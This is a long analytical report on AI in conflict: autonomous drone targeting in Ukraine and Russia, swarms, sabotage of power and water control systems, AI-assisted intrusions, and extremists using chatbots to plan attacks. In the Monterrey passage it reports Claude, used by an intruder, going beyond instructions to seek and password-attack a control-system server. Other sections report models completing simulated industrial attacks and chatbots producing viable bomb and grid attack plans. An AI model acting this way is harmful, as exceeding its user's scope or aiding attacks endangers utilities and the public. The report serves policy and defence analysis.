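The developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drone announced serial production in May 2025 and said it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Molfar and AIN found that Russia also uses long-range drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator. Ukrainian intelligence reports that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose their own targets.

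The evidence that missiles choose their own targets is weaker than the evidence that drones do. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that it had found a small commercial computer, of a type common in robotics, inside Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The computer could run software that chooses targets, but it could equally well match images of the terrain to navigate, as the Tomahawk did forty years ago with much cruder electronics.

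### What the success rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Its study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies, some of which make the software. No one appears to have compared drones with and without the software against the same targets under the same jamming. Units may also have given the new drones to their better crews, or to the crews facing the worst jamming, where a drone without the software would almost always fail.

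CSIS also reports that a unit now needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this follows arithmetically from the success rates and isn't separate evidence. At 10 to 20 percent, a unit needs five to ten drones on average for one success, and at 70 to 80 percent it needs fewer than two. The definition of success is also not very strict, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at a particular point on it. That may be good enough against a supply truck on an empty road, but it is a worse standard in a town.

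Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In Hipp's demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle. That percentage is the model's own confidence score, and it doesn't measure how often the model is right or how many vehicles it fails to notice. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously, told the same publication that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on.

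The defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but it has published no error rate. Russian crews have begun painting zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse the software. The stripes are one of several causes of recognition errors, which a later section discusses.

### Drones reported to have chosen for themselves

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine, then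 switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searched a set area and attacked whatever they found.

The people who ran the test chose the area and the moment of launch. They also decided, in effect, that anything the drones detected in the area was a target. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones selected only which detected person or object to fly into. They had no instruction to spare a medic, a wounded man or a civilian who had stayed behind, so only the choice of area could separate targets from people who should be spared. After launch there was no video and no connection to the drones, so nobody could watch the attack or call it off.

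Nobody saw the drones kill anyone. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). That is plausible, but artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same men on such a busy stretch of the front. The only named source is a drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Kokhanovskyy said that his company had not repeated the test. If the method had clearly worked better than piloted drones, somebody would probably have tried it again, although worries about friendly fire and the law would also explain why they did not.

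The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals in the wreckage. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and code that, they said, listed the types of object it was trained to attack.

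A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that the drone chose its target, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The claim that it chose a target depends on its code, and therefore on the word of Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

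According to Ukraine, a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city and left the drone to select its exact target there, apparently propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded close by, without reaching the tanks. The software may therefore have recognised the tanks but flown the drone badly.

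Drones that select their own targets may have caused earlier deaths that nobody could attribute to them. The Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian expert who reported in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones per day that selected targets without an operator's approval. At that rate, Russia would have launched about a thousand in a month. Either many of them did not choose their own targets, or investigators seldom recovered enough of a drone to tell. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and the investigators in Zaporizhzhia would have learned much less from a drone with an encrypted computer.

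Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

In Sweden, a drone picked its own target during a trial on a snow-covered test range in January 2026. The trial attracted wide notice only in September. The small drone, made by the defence manufacturer BAE Systems, ran software from Scaleout Systems. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes how the drone detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge.

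In the strike that Amir (2026) describes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people defined the mission and its limits and pressed the button that started it. Amir stresses that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not need to use it. The drone selected which object to attack, but its criteria for a valuable target must also have come from people, whether they wrote down a ranking or trained the software on examples.

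The software did not need the link to find, rank and attack the vehicle, so a drone like this could presumably do the same under jamming. However, the test range held only what the organisers had put there, and an engineering vehicle in the snow with no civilian traffic around it is about as easy for a program to recognise as a target gets. BAE Systems did not mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event.

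| Case | What people decided | What the software decided | Could a person step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terminal guidance | The individual target | How to steer the last stretch | Yes, until the link fails |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drone, as the ministry describes it | The map square and the types of equipment to look for | The approach, and possibly the individual target | Unclear |
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | The area, the time, and that anything found there was a target | Which person or object to hit | No |
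| Swedish trial, January 2026 | The mission, the area, the limits and the start | Which of several objects to hit | Yes, a pilot stood by |
| Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The petrol station and the types of object to attack | Which object to hit there | No, on the Ukrainian evidence |

The Swedish software had the most demanding task of the five, comparing and ranking several objects. The Chasiv Yar drones had almost nothing to compare, but their case is far more troubling. How sophisticated the onboard software is tells us little about how much control a commander has given up. That depends more on the size of the area, what else is in it, and whether anyone can recall the drone after losing contact, which a later section discusses.

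### Swarms

In all of these cases, each drone chooses its target separately, even when several fly together. In a swarm, the drones coordinate. Suppose that six drones reach a valley where three launchers are hidden. If each drone acts alone, all six may dive at the launcher that is easiest to see. In a swarm, a drone that spots a launcher sends its position to the others, so only one of them needs to see it. The drones then divide the targets, perhaps by sending the nearest two to each launcher, and divide them again if the enemy shoots one drone down. No drone has to be in charge, because they all reach the same answer if they apply the same rule to the same shared information.

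A swarm's weak point is that its drones usually share information about the battlefield by radio, which can be jammed. Jamming gives designers a reason to make single drones autonomous, but it also cuts the links that a swarm depends on. A drone that misses a message may attack a launcher that two others have already destroyed. Designers can reduce this problem by dividing the targets among the drones before launch, but the swarm then can't adapt to what it finds, and that ability is the main reason to build one.

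In early 2025 CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments, and that nobody had yet developed drones that communicate, decide and adapt together. A few months later, the Institute for the Study of War used the word "swarm" more loosely, for six Russian drones whose differently coloured wings let them recognise one another. But a drone can't tell from wing colour which target its neighbour is about to hit.

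The same doubt applies to the six or so drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in 2026. If none of them transmitted, they could not have shared targets by radio. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones at Chasiv Yar a small swarm but does not mention them exchanging information. The Swedish demonstration used a single drone, so it showed that a drone could rank targets, but not that several could divide targets among themselves.

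Ukraine has also combat-tested a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones as far as 300 kilometres and releases them. Fedorov said in May 2025 that it could find and strike targets by itself, but the Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the drone was. Its main achievement is range. The three aircraft travel together and then separate, so they don't need to divide targets among themselves in flight.

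In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions without any infantry. It was the most elaborate joint attack in the CSIS study. The ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns while the drones attacked from above. People operated every machine by remote control, without needing swarm software, though the attack could easily have looked like a swarm from a Russian trench. To identify a real swarm, investigators would need the messages that the drones exchanged, or footage of surviving drones switching targets after a loss without an operator's command.

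## Sabotage of power, water and industrial plants through their control systems

An attacker who takes over a power station's industrial control system, the computers that run its equipment, may be able to stop or damage the station without a drone or a missile. Sensors report pressures, flows and voltages to controllers, small rugged computers that respond by opening valves, starting pumps or tripping circuit breakers. Operators watch the results on screens. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator in a test that used only computer commands.

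### From the office network to the machinery

When a power company or water utility reports a hack, the intruder has usually entered its office network, which holds email, bills and customer records. Such a hack can still interrupt a physical service. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, chose to shut it down for several days after criminals locked some of its office computers. The attack didn't damage any machinery.

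To break machinery, an intruder has to get from the office network to the control system. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators relied for decades on keeping control systems isolated. Many operators have since connected these systems to office software and to engineers who work remotely. Some controllers are even reachable from the open internet. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that their number is still rising despite published warnings and hacking campaigns.

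The intruder then has to understand the physical process. A controller may label a pump only as "P-104" and store its speed as a bare number. Someone who changes the number at random will probably set off an alarm or cause a short stoppage. To do lasting damage, they need to know what the pump feeds, how much stress the pipes can take, and how the rest of the plant will react over the next few minutes or hours. Two water plants with identical controllers can differ in all these respects.

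Safety equipment may stop even a well-chosen command from causing damage. Refineries, chemical plants and other dangerous sites usually have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, which shuts the process down when a reading passes a set limit. Other protections don't depend on software. A mechanical relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, whatever the computers command, and a dosing pump may be too small to deliver a dangerous amount of a chemical. Operators may also notice a problem, disconnect the control system and run the plant by hand.

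### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid and Triton

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges and continued enriching uranium. Most researchers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers worldwide but did no known physical damage outside Natanz, because its developers had designed it to act only on equipment arranged like the equipment there. They knew the plant in great detail and reportedly practised on real centrifuges of the same type.

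On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The attackers also disabled communication equipment, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely, and crews drove out to close them by hand. This was easier because the grid was old and the staff still knew how to run it manually. They had to run some substations that way for months.

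In the attack of 17 December 2016, malicious software later named Industroyer sent the commands that people had sent the year before. It disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. Joe Slowik, an industrial-security analyst, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices, so that equipment might be damaged when engineers switched the power back on, but an error in the attackers' code prevented this. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for both attacks.

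In 2017 the intruders behind the Triton attack got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. This access could have allowed later sabotage to cause an explosion or release toxic gas. Instead, the intruders' software triggered a fault in the controllers, and the plant shut down safely, once in June and again in August. The company lost production, but nobody was hurt. The first shutdown looked like an ordinary equipment fault, so the intruders stayed in the network until the second exposed them. The US government later imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute for its part in the attack.

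### AI in real intrusions

The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion took place in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial-security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written programs. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown intruder broke into the utility's office network during a larger campaign that stole data from Mexican government bodies. Claude planned the work and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

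While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the control system. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary for the water industry, the intruder had not explicitly told Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude judged the server a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder entered the control system.

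The Monterrey case is therefore data theft with a failed attempt to go further. Dragos concluded that current AI models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but made such systems easier to find for intruders already in the office network. Its restrained assessment is more credible because the company sells protection for industrial plants and has no commercial reason to play down the threat.

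A campaign in the United States came closer to sabotage. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers. SecurityWeek reports that the tools can tamper with a controller's memory, its settings and the program it runs. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were unidentified. The agencies called the campaign an "active threat" but described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. They said poorly protected sites could suffer equipment damage and safety incidents.

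AI has gone further in espionage than in sabotage. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 as the first large one that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It adds that in August 2026 suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. These cases are weak evidence about sabotage, because a spy only has to copy files and doesn't need to work out what a pump does or get past a safety system.

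### Tests on simulated plants

AI agents have done more in laboratory tests than attackers are known to have done with them in real plants. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results for two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and the other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

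At first no model completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both failed at the ordinary office-network steps, before they reached the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Those attempts therefore did not test how well the models would handle industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the office network in six of ten. Ten attempts at each are too few to show that the industrial network was harder.

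The ranges had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. Results like these go out of date quickly. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then exceeded that trend.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, October 2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios involving physical machinery in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment. This is the strongest public evidence that AI can get from the office network to the machinery. However, moving equipment is much easier than breaking it,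 especially if a safety system is there to prevent the damage.

The security company Frenos tested planning alone. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, describes how its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to put together the steps to a set objective. Over 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, the results varied widely:

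- Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time.
- Three that the researchers considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent of attempts.
- The best foreign open-weight model managed 36 percent, and the best American one 5 percent.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether the three best are available to the public. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks right may fail on real equipment. But the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Harry Thomas, the company's technology chief, said better tools could have improved the results.

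A smaller test by another security company, Forescout, gives a better idea of how much expertise such an attack requires. Its researchers had already built a working attack on one controller, and they used Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours* reports that the work cost $536, took eight hours, needed a great deal of help from the researchers, and permanently destroyed one piece of hardware. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that large hurdles remain without human guidance. A laboratory can replace a ruined device and try again, but the same failure in a working plant would probably lead an engineer to investigate.

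RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of this kind should include active defenders, and AISI is adding defences to its new ranges. Until results from tests with defenders are available, the success rates show only what AI can do to a plant that nobody is actively defending, which may be close to the situation at some small utilities.

### Whether attackers still need specialists

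The agencies that issued the August warning say, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. Dragos found nothing new in the methods used at Monterrey. Both can be right, since a method specialists have known for years is still dangerous when many more people can use it.

Building Stuxnet required people who could break into computers, engineers who knew the controllers, and experts on what would damage a centrifuge. AI has gone furthest in replacing the people who break in. Booz Allen found that a leading model could carry out a whole intrusion into a real network on its own, typically ending in control of the network's accounts. A saboteur who got that far would still have most of the work left to do. AI has also begun to replace the control engineers. The Monterrey intruder showed no meaningful knowledge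 of industrial systems, and Claude supplied that knowledge. The Forescout test suggests that AI is still far from fully replacing these engineers.

Knowledge of the particular plant is harder to get, though perhaps not as hard as it sounds. Much of it is in drawings, manuals and maintenance records, which companies often keep on the office network. A language model can read thousands of pages of these in an afternoon. But drawings go out of date, and they rarely show how a forty-year-old pump behaves when a valve behind it closes. Without a replica of the plant, an attacker has to experiment on the real one, where every failed attempt may alert the operators.

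Independent safety equipment remains a strong obstacle. A relief valve works as well against an AI agent as against a person, and an agent that controls the main process can't switch off a safety system it has no connection to. The Triton intruders did reach the safety controllers, but a fault in their own software exposed them, and a coding error limited the 2016 attack in Ukraine. Language models are good at finding errors in code, so defenders should not count on attackers making the same kind of mistake again.

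Manual operation shortens an outage if there are enough trained people. Ukrainian crews coped with about 30 substations in 2015, but they would have struggled with 300. A shortage of specialists among attackers has probably kept the number of simultaneous attacks low, because a state with few expert teams can prepare only a few at once. AI agents could work on many plants in parallel. Even if each attack did no more harm than the one in 2015, together they could exceed what repair crews can handle.

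Industrial systems can malfunction when they receive unexpected network traffic, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. A novice with an AI agent might stop a water plant without understanding how it works, or without meaning to. In the near term, an increase in short interruptions therefore seems more likely than another Stuxnet. There is good evidence that AI helps intruders reach control systems, and some that it helps them operate the equipment, but hardly any that it can do lasting damage to a plant with working safety systems.

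### What defenders gain

Defenders can use AI to practise. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude re-enact attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The researchers described an attack in plain language, and Claude carried it out with tools they had prepared. When a tool failed, Claude switched to another known technique. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack with a model from summer 2025 took three hours instead of several weeks. Defenders can now repeat an attack after each change to their network to see whether the change helped.

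AI intruders can also fall for decoys. Booz Allen tested false credentials and services that lure an attacking agent into revealing itself, together with automatic responses such as isolating a computer. It reports that this combination cut "attacker coverage" by more than 95 percent in a controlled test with a two-hour limit. The company has a commercial interest in such results, and real attackers can take more than two hours. In a plant, automatically isolating the wrong computer could also stop the process the defenders want to protect.

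Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how fast utilities can make repairs. A model may find a weakness in minutes, but the utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to fix it, because testing and upgrades can interrupt the service. Many utilities are also short of staff and money. Sabin lists schemes that the White House, AI companies and security organisations began in the weeks before October 2026 to lower the cost. Dragos advises utilities to monitor traffic inside the control network as well, since firewalls and passwords will sometimes fail, although a password did keep Claude out at Monterrey.

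### Spying or preparing an attack

Suppose a power company finds that an intruder has spent eight months in its network, mapped the connections to the control system and copied the engineers' passwords, but damaged nothing. The intruder could be a spy who wants to know how much electricity a naval base uses, or a saboteur who plans to black out the base in a war. Only the saboteur would go on to send a harmful command, and that step comes last and may take only minutes.

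A government whose hackers break into a network may not have decided how to use the access. It can start by collecting information, keep the access for years and then use it for an attack, with no earlier sign that its plan had changed. It may even want the other side to discover the intrusion and take it as a threat.

Investigators therefore infer the purpose from what the intruder looks for. Stolen customer records suggest crime or spying, while long-term access to a system with little worth stealing suggests sabotage. In February 2024 the US government applied this reasoning to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group it links to the Chinese state. The group had kept access to some American infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. Officials judged that its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, and that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis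 or war. China denied this. The American judgement is plausible, but it is an inference about future intentions.

Interference with a safety system, as in the Triton attack, is stronger evidence of sabotage because a spy has little to learn there. So are tools that can rewrite a controller's program, like those in the August 2026 warning, since a spy only needs to read the program. But an intelligence service may build such tools for a war it hopes to avoid, so the tools do not prove that an attack is coming.

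AI makes it harder to infer an intruder's intent from the evidence. An agent told to explore a whole network may find the control system and try to enter it, whether or not its user wants it to. An investigator who had seen only the password attempts at Monterrey could have concluded that someone was preparing to attack the city's water supply, although the intruder had apparently come for data. A later section discusses how far an AI system might go without orders.

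AI may also make intruders harder to identify. Analysts often recognise a group by its tools and habits, and new code written by a model for each intrusion contains fewer of these clues. Dragos found no overlap between the Monterrey intruder and any group it tracks. RAND observed one AI model building on another's progress in breaking into a system, and warned that such attacks could further complicate attribution. Blaming the wrong state could escalate a conflict.

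The company can remove the intruder without knowing whether the intruder meant to spy or sabotage. Its government has a harder decision, because retaliating against a spy could start the conflict the government wanted to deter, while waiting could leave a second, undiscovered intruder free to cut the power. In a crisis, the government would have more reason to suspect sabotage but would have to investigate faster.

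## Attacks by small groups and individuals with the help of AI

Armed groups and lone attackers have fewer people and less expertise than the states that built Maven and Stuxnet, so a tool that can stand in for an expert could matter more to them. Many already use chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. But people now use chatbots to plan all sorts of things, so we can't tell from the count whether AI made these plotters more dangerous.

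### Which barriers AI lowers

Much of the knowledge an attacker needs has been in libraries and on the internet for decades, but it is scattered and full of mistakes. A language model can gather it, explain it to a beginner and help turn it into a plan. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, two for vehicle bombs and two for attacks on the electricity grid. GAO says the information "wasn't new", but the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

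GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, so they are better evidence than an unchecked transcript that sounds convincing. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, and its investigators are probably better planners than most would-be attackers.

Software on a drone can reduce the need for piloting skill more than a chatbot can. An armed group that obtained the autonomous drones used in Ukraine, which are easy to learn to operate, would need fewer trained pilots. AI could also help a group without experienced commanders coordinate an attack, for example by advising it on timing and how to divide up the tasks.

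A chatbot can't supply the materials, so attackers still have to buy, store and perhaps test them without a seller, neighbour or relative calling the police. Asking a chatbot may make secrecy harder, because the company running it can read the conversation. Attackers also have to be willing to kill, and often to die. Besides giving technical advice, AI may influence that willingness, since ICCT cites research arguing that chatbots' design tends to reinforce radicalisation.

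### Drone attacks by armed groups

In an article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Broekaert and Clarke summarise the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. Chatbots fit this description, as small drones did a decade ago.

The Islamic State modified commercial drones to fight Iraqi and American-backed forces. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded after Kurdish fighters brought it down, killing two of them. During the battle for Mosul a few months later, the group's pilots dropped small grenades on Iraqi troops, sometimes with about a dozen drones overhead at once. People flew these drones by remote control, using live video.

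The Houthis, a large group that controls much of northern Yemen, attack over much longer distances. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv, well over 1,500 kilometres away. Long-range drones of this type typically fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so they don't need a pilot or the ability to recognise anything when they arrive.

Mexican cartels mostly use drones to drop explosives on rivals, soldiers and police. Mexico's defence ministry counted five such attacks in 2020 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Piloting skill still matters to the cartels. In 2025 Ukraine's security service reportedly investigated whether cartel members had joined the country's foreign volunteers to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones.

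None of these attacks involved a documented AI function on the drone. Nor did an attempted attack on a military base in north-east Nigeria, in which Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a faction of the jihadist movement Boko Haram, sent four drones carrying grenades. *Digital Shadows*, an article on extremists' use of technology in the region, describes it as the group's first use of drones for a direct attack. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that some former Boko Haram members say they used AI to build better armed drones, meaning that they asked a chatbot for advice.

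Armed groups may well acquire terminal guidance next, now that Ukraine fits it to large numbers of cheap drones. To confirm that a group had used it, investigators would need to recover the drone's computer and find out what the software did, as in Zaporizhzhia.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence of an armed group using chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had special units that asked chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. Foreign trainers, some with links to the Islamic State, brought laptops and taught selected commanders, including 30 to 50 people in one session. Most of this use dates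 from 2024.

The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, then learned "with the help of AI" that 20 were sometimes enough. AI may have helped, but the group could have drawn the same conclusion from its losses.

Advice from AI was sometimes useless without the skill to carry it out. According to The Decoder, ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross the trenches around army bases. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump.

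HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage, that several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites. Interviews with former members can't establish that these improvements made such operations possible. The Islamic State flew drones in large numbers over Mosul in 2017, years before chatbots could have advised it.

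### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and the cases since

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the fuel and fireworks in the vehicle exploded. The blast slightly injured several people and barely damaged the hotel. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said that ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build the device (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given only information already public online, along with warnings. Experts in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed on whether ChatGPT's role should raise concern.

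The police recovered the chat history from Livelsberger's phone, which established what he had asked ChatGPT about and helped confirm that he had acted alone. They have not shown publicly that any answer changed what he built, and a week after the explosion they were still unsure what had set it off. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, reports that the local investigation ended when the Defense Department classified his manifesto.

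Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him and injured others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that Bartkus researched powerful explosions in January. Three days later, an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, came to stay with him for two weeks, and the two men ran "experiments" in the garage. Park had already shipped Bartkus a large quantity of a chemical that can be used in explosives. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the allegations against him.

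The deadliest attack linked to a chatbot so far is the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Police allege that the 18-year-old attacker killed eight people, wounded roughly 25 more and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave practical help and generated shooting scenarios. No court has yet tested these claims.

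Even less is known about other cases. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They said only that he allegedly used AI in the "potential planning". According to an article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI because the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

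### What the attacker could have done without AI

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same person could have done with search engines, manuals and friends. The individual attacks are weak evidence of uplift. Livelsberger was a trained soldier who used fireworks and fuel, and he could have looked up the answers elsewhere. Bartkus had an accomplice with handwritten notes on explosives. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Park allegedly began buying the chemical in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A mass shooting takes little technical knowledge.

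Chat logs alone can't show whether a chatbot helped an attacker. A log records what someone asked, but people also ask about things they already know, to check them. The log doesn't show whether the user followed the answer, or whether a web search would have found the same information a few minutes later. And as chatbots replace search engines, more attackers will leave chat logs behind even if chatbots give them no advantage.

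The known cases are also a skewed sample. Investigators read the logs of people who attacked or got caught, and rarely hear about people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, or who failed because it gave them wrong information.

Investigators can learn more by comparing the chat log with purchases, drafts and the device itself. If an attacker changed a plan right after the chatbot answered, and in the way it suggested, the chatbot probably made a difference. To measure the average effect, researchers can have some people plan with AI and others with only the internet, then have experts grade the plans without knowing which is which. RAND ran a similar study on biological attacks and reported in January 2024 that access to a language model made no statistically significant difference. The models it tested were far weaker than today's, so the result offers little reassurance about current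 ones.

AI's help can matter even if all the information was already public. Someone who has to spend weeks on research may lose interest, confide in a friend or make a mistake that the police notice. If AI cuts the research to an afternoon, more people may get as far as buying materials, and the police have less time to find them. GAO's test is stronger evidence for this concern than any of the individual attacks.

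### What companies, drone makers and the police do

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that could meaningfully enable violence. Automated systems scan conversations for warning signs, and trained staff review flagged conversations. OpenAI can then ban the user, and it tells the police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

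In the Tumbler Ridge case, scanning flagged the suspect's account. The reviewers banned it but saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not contact the police. The suspect also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that under the company's newer rules it would refer the first account to the police. Under those rules, a referral no longer depends on whether the user named a target, a method and a time.

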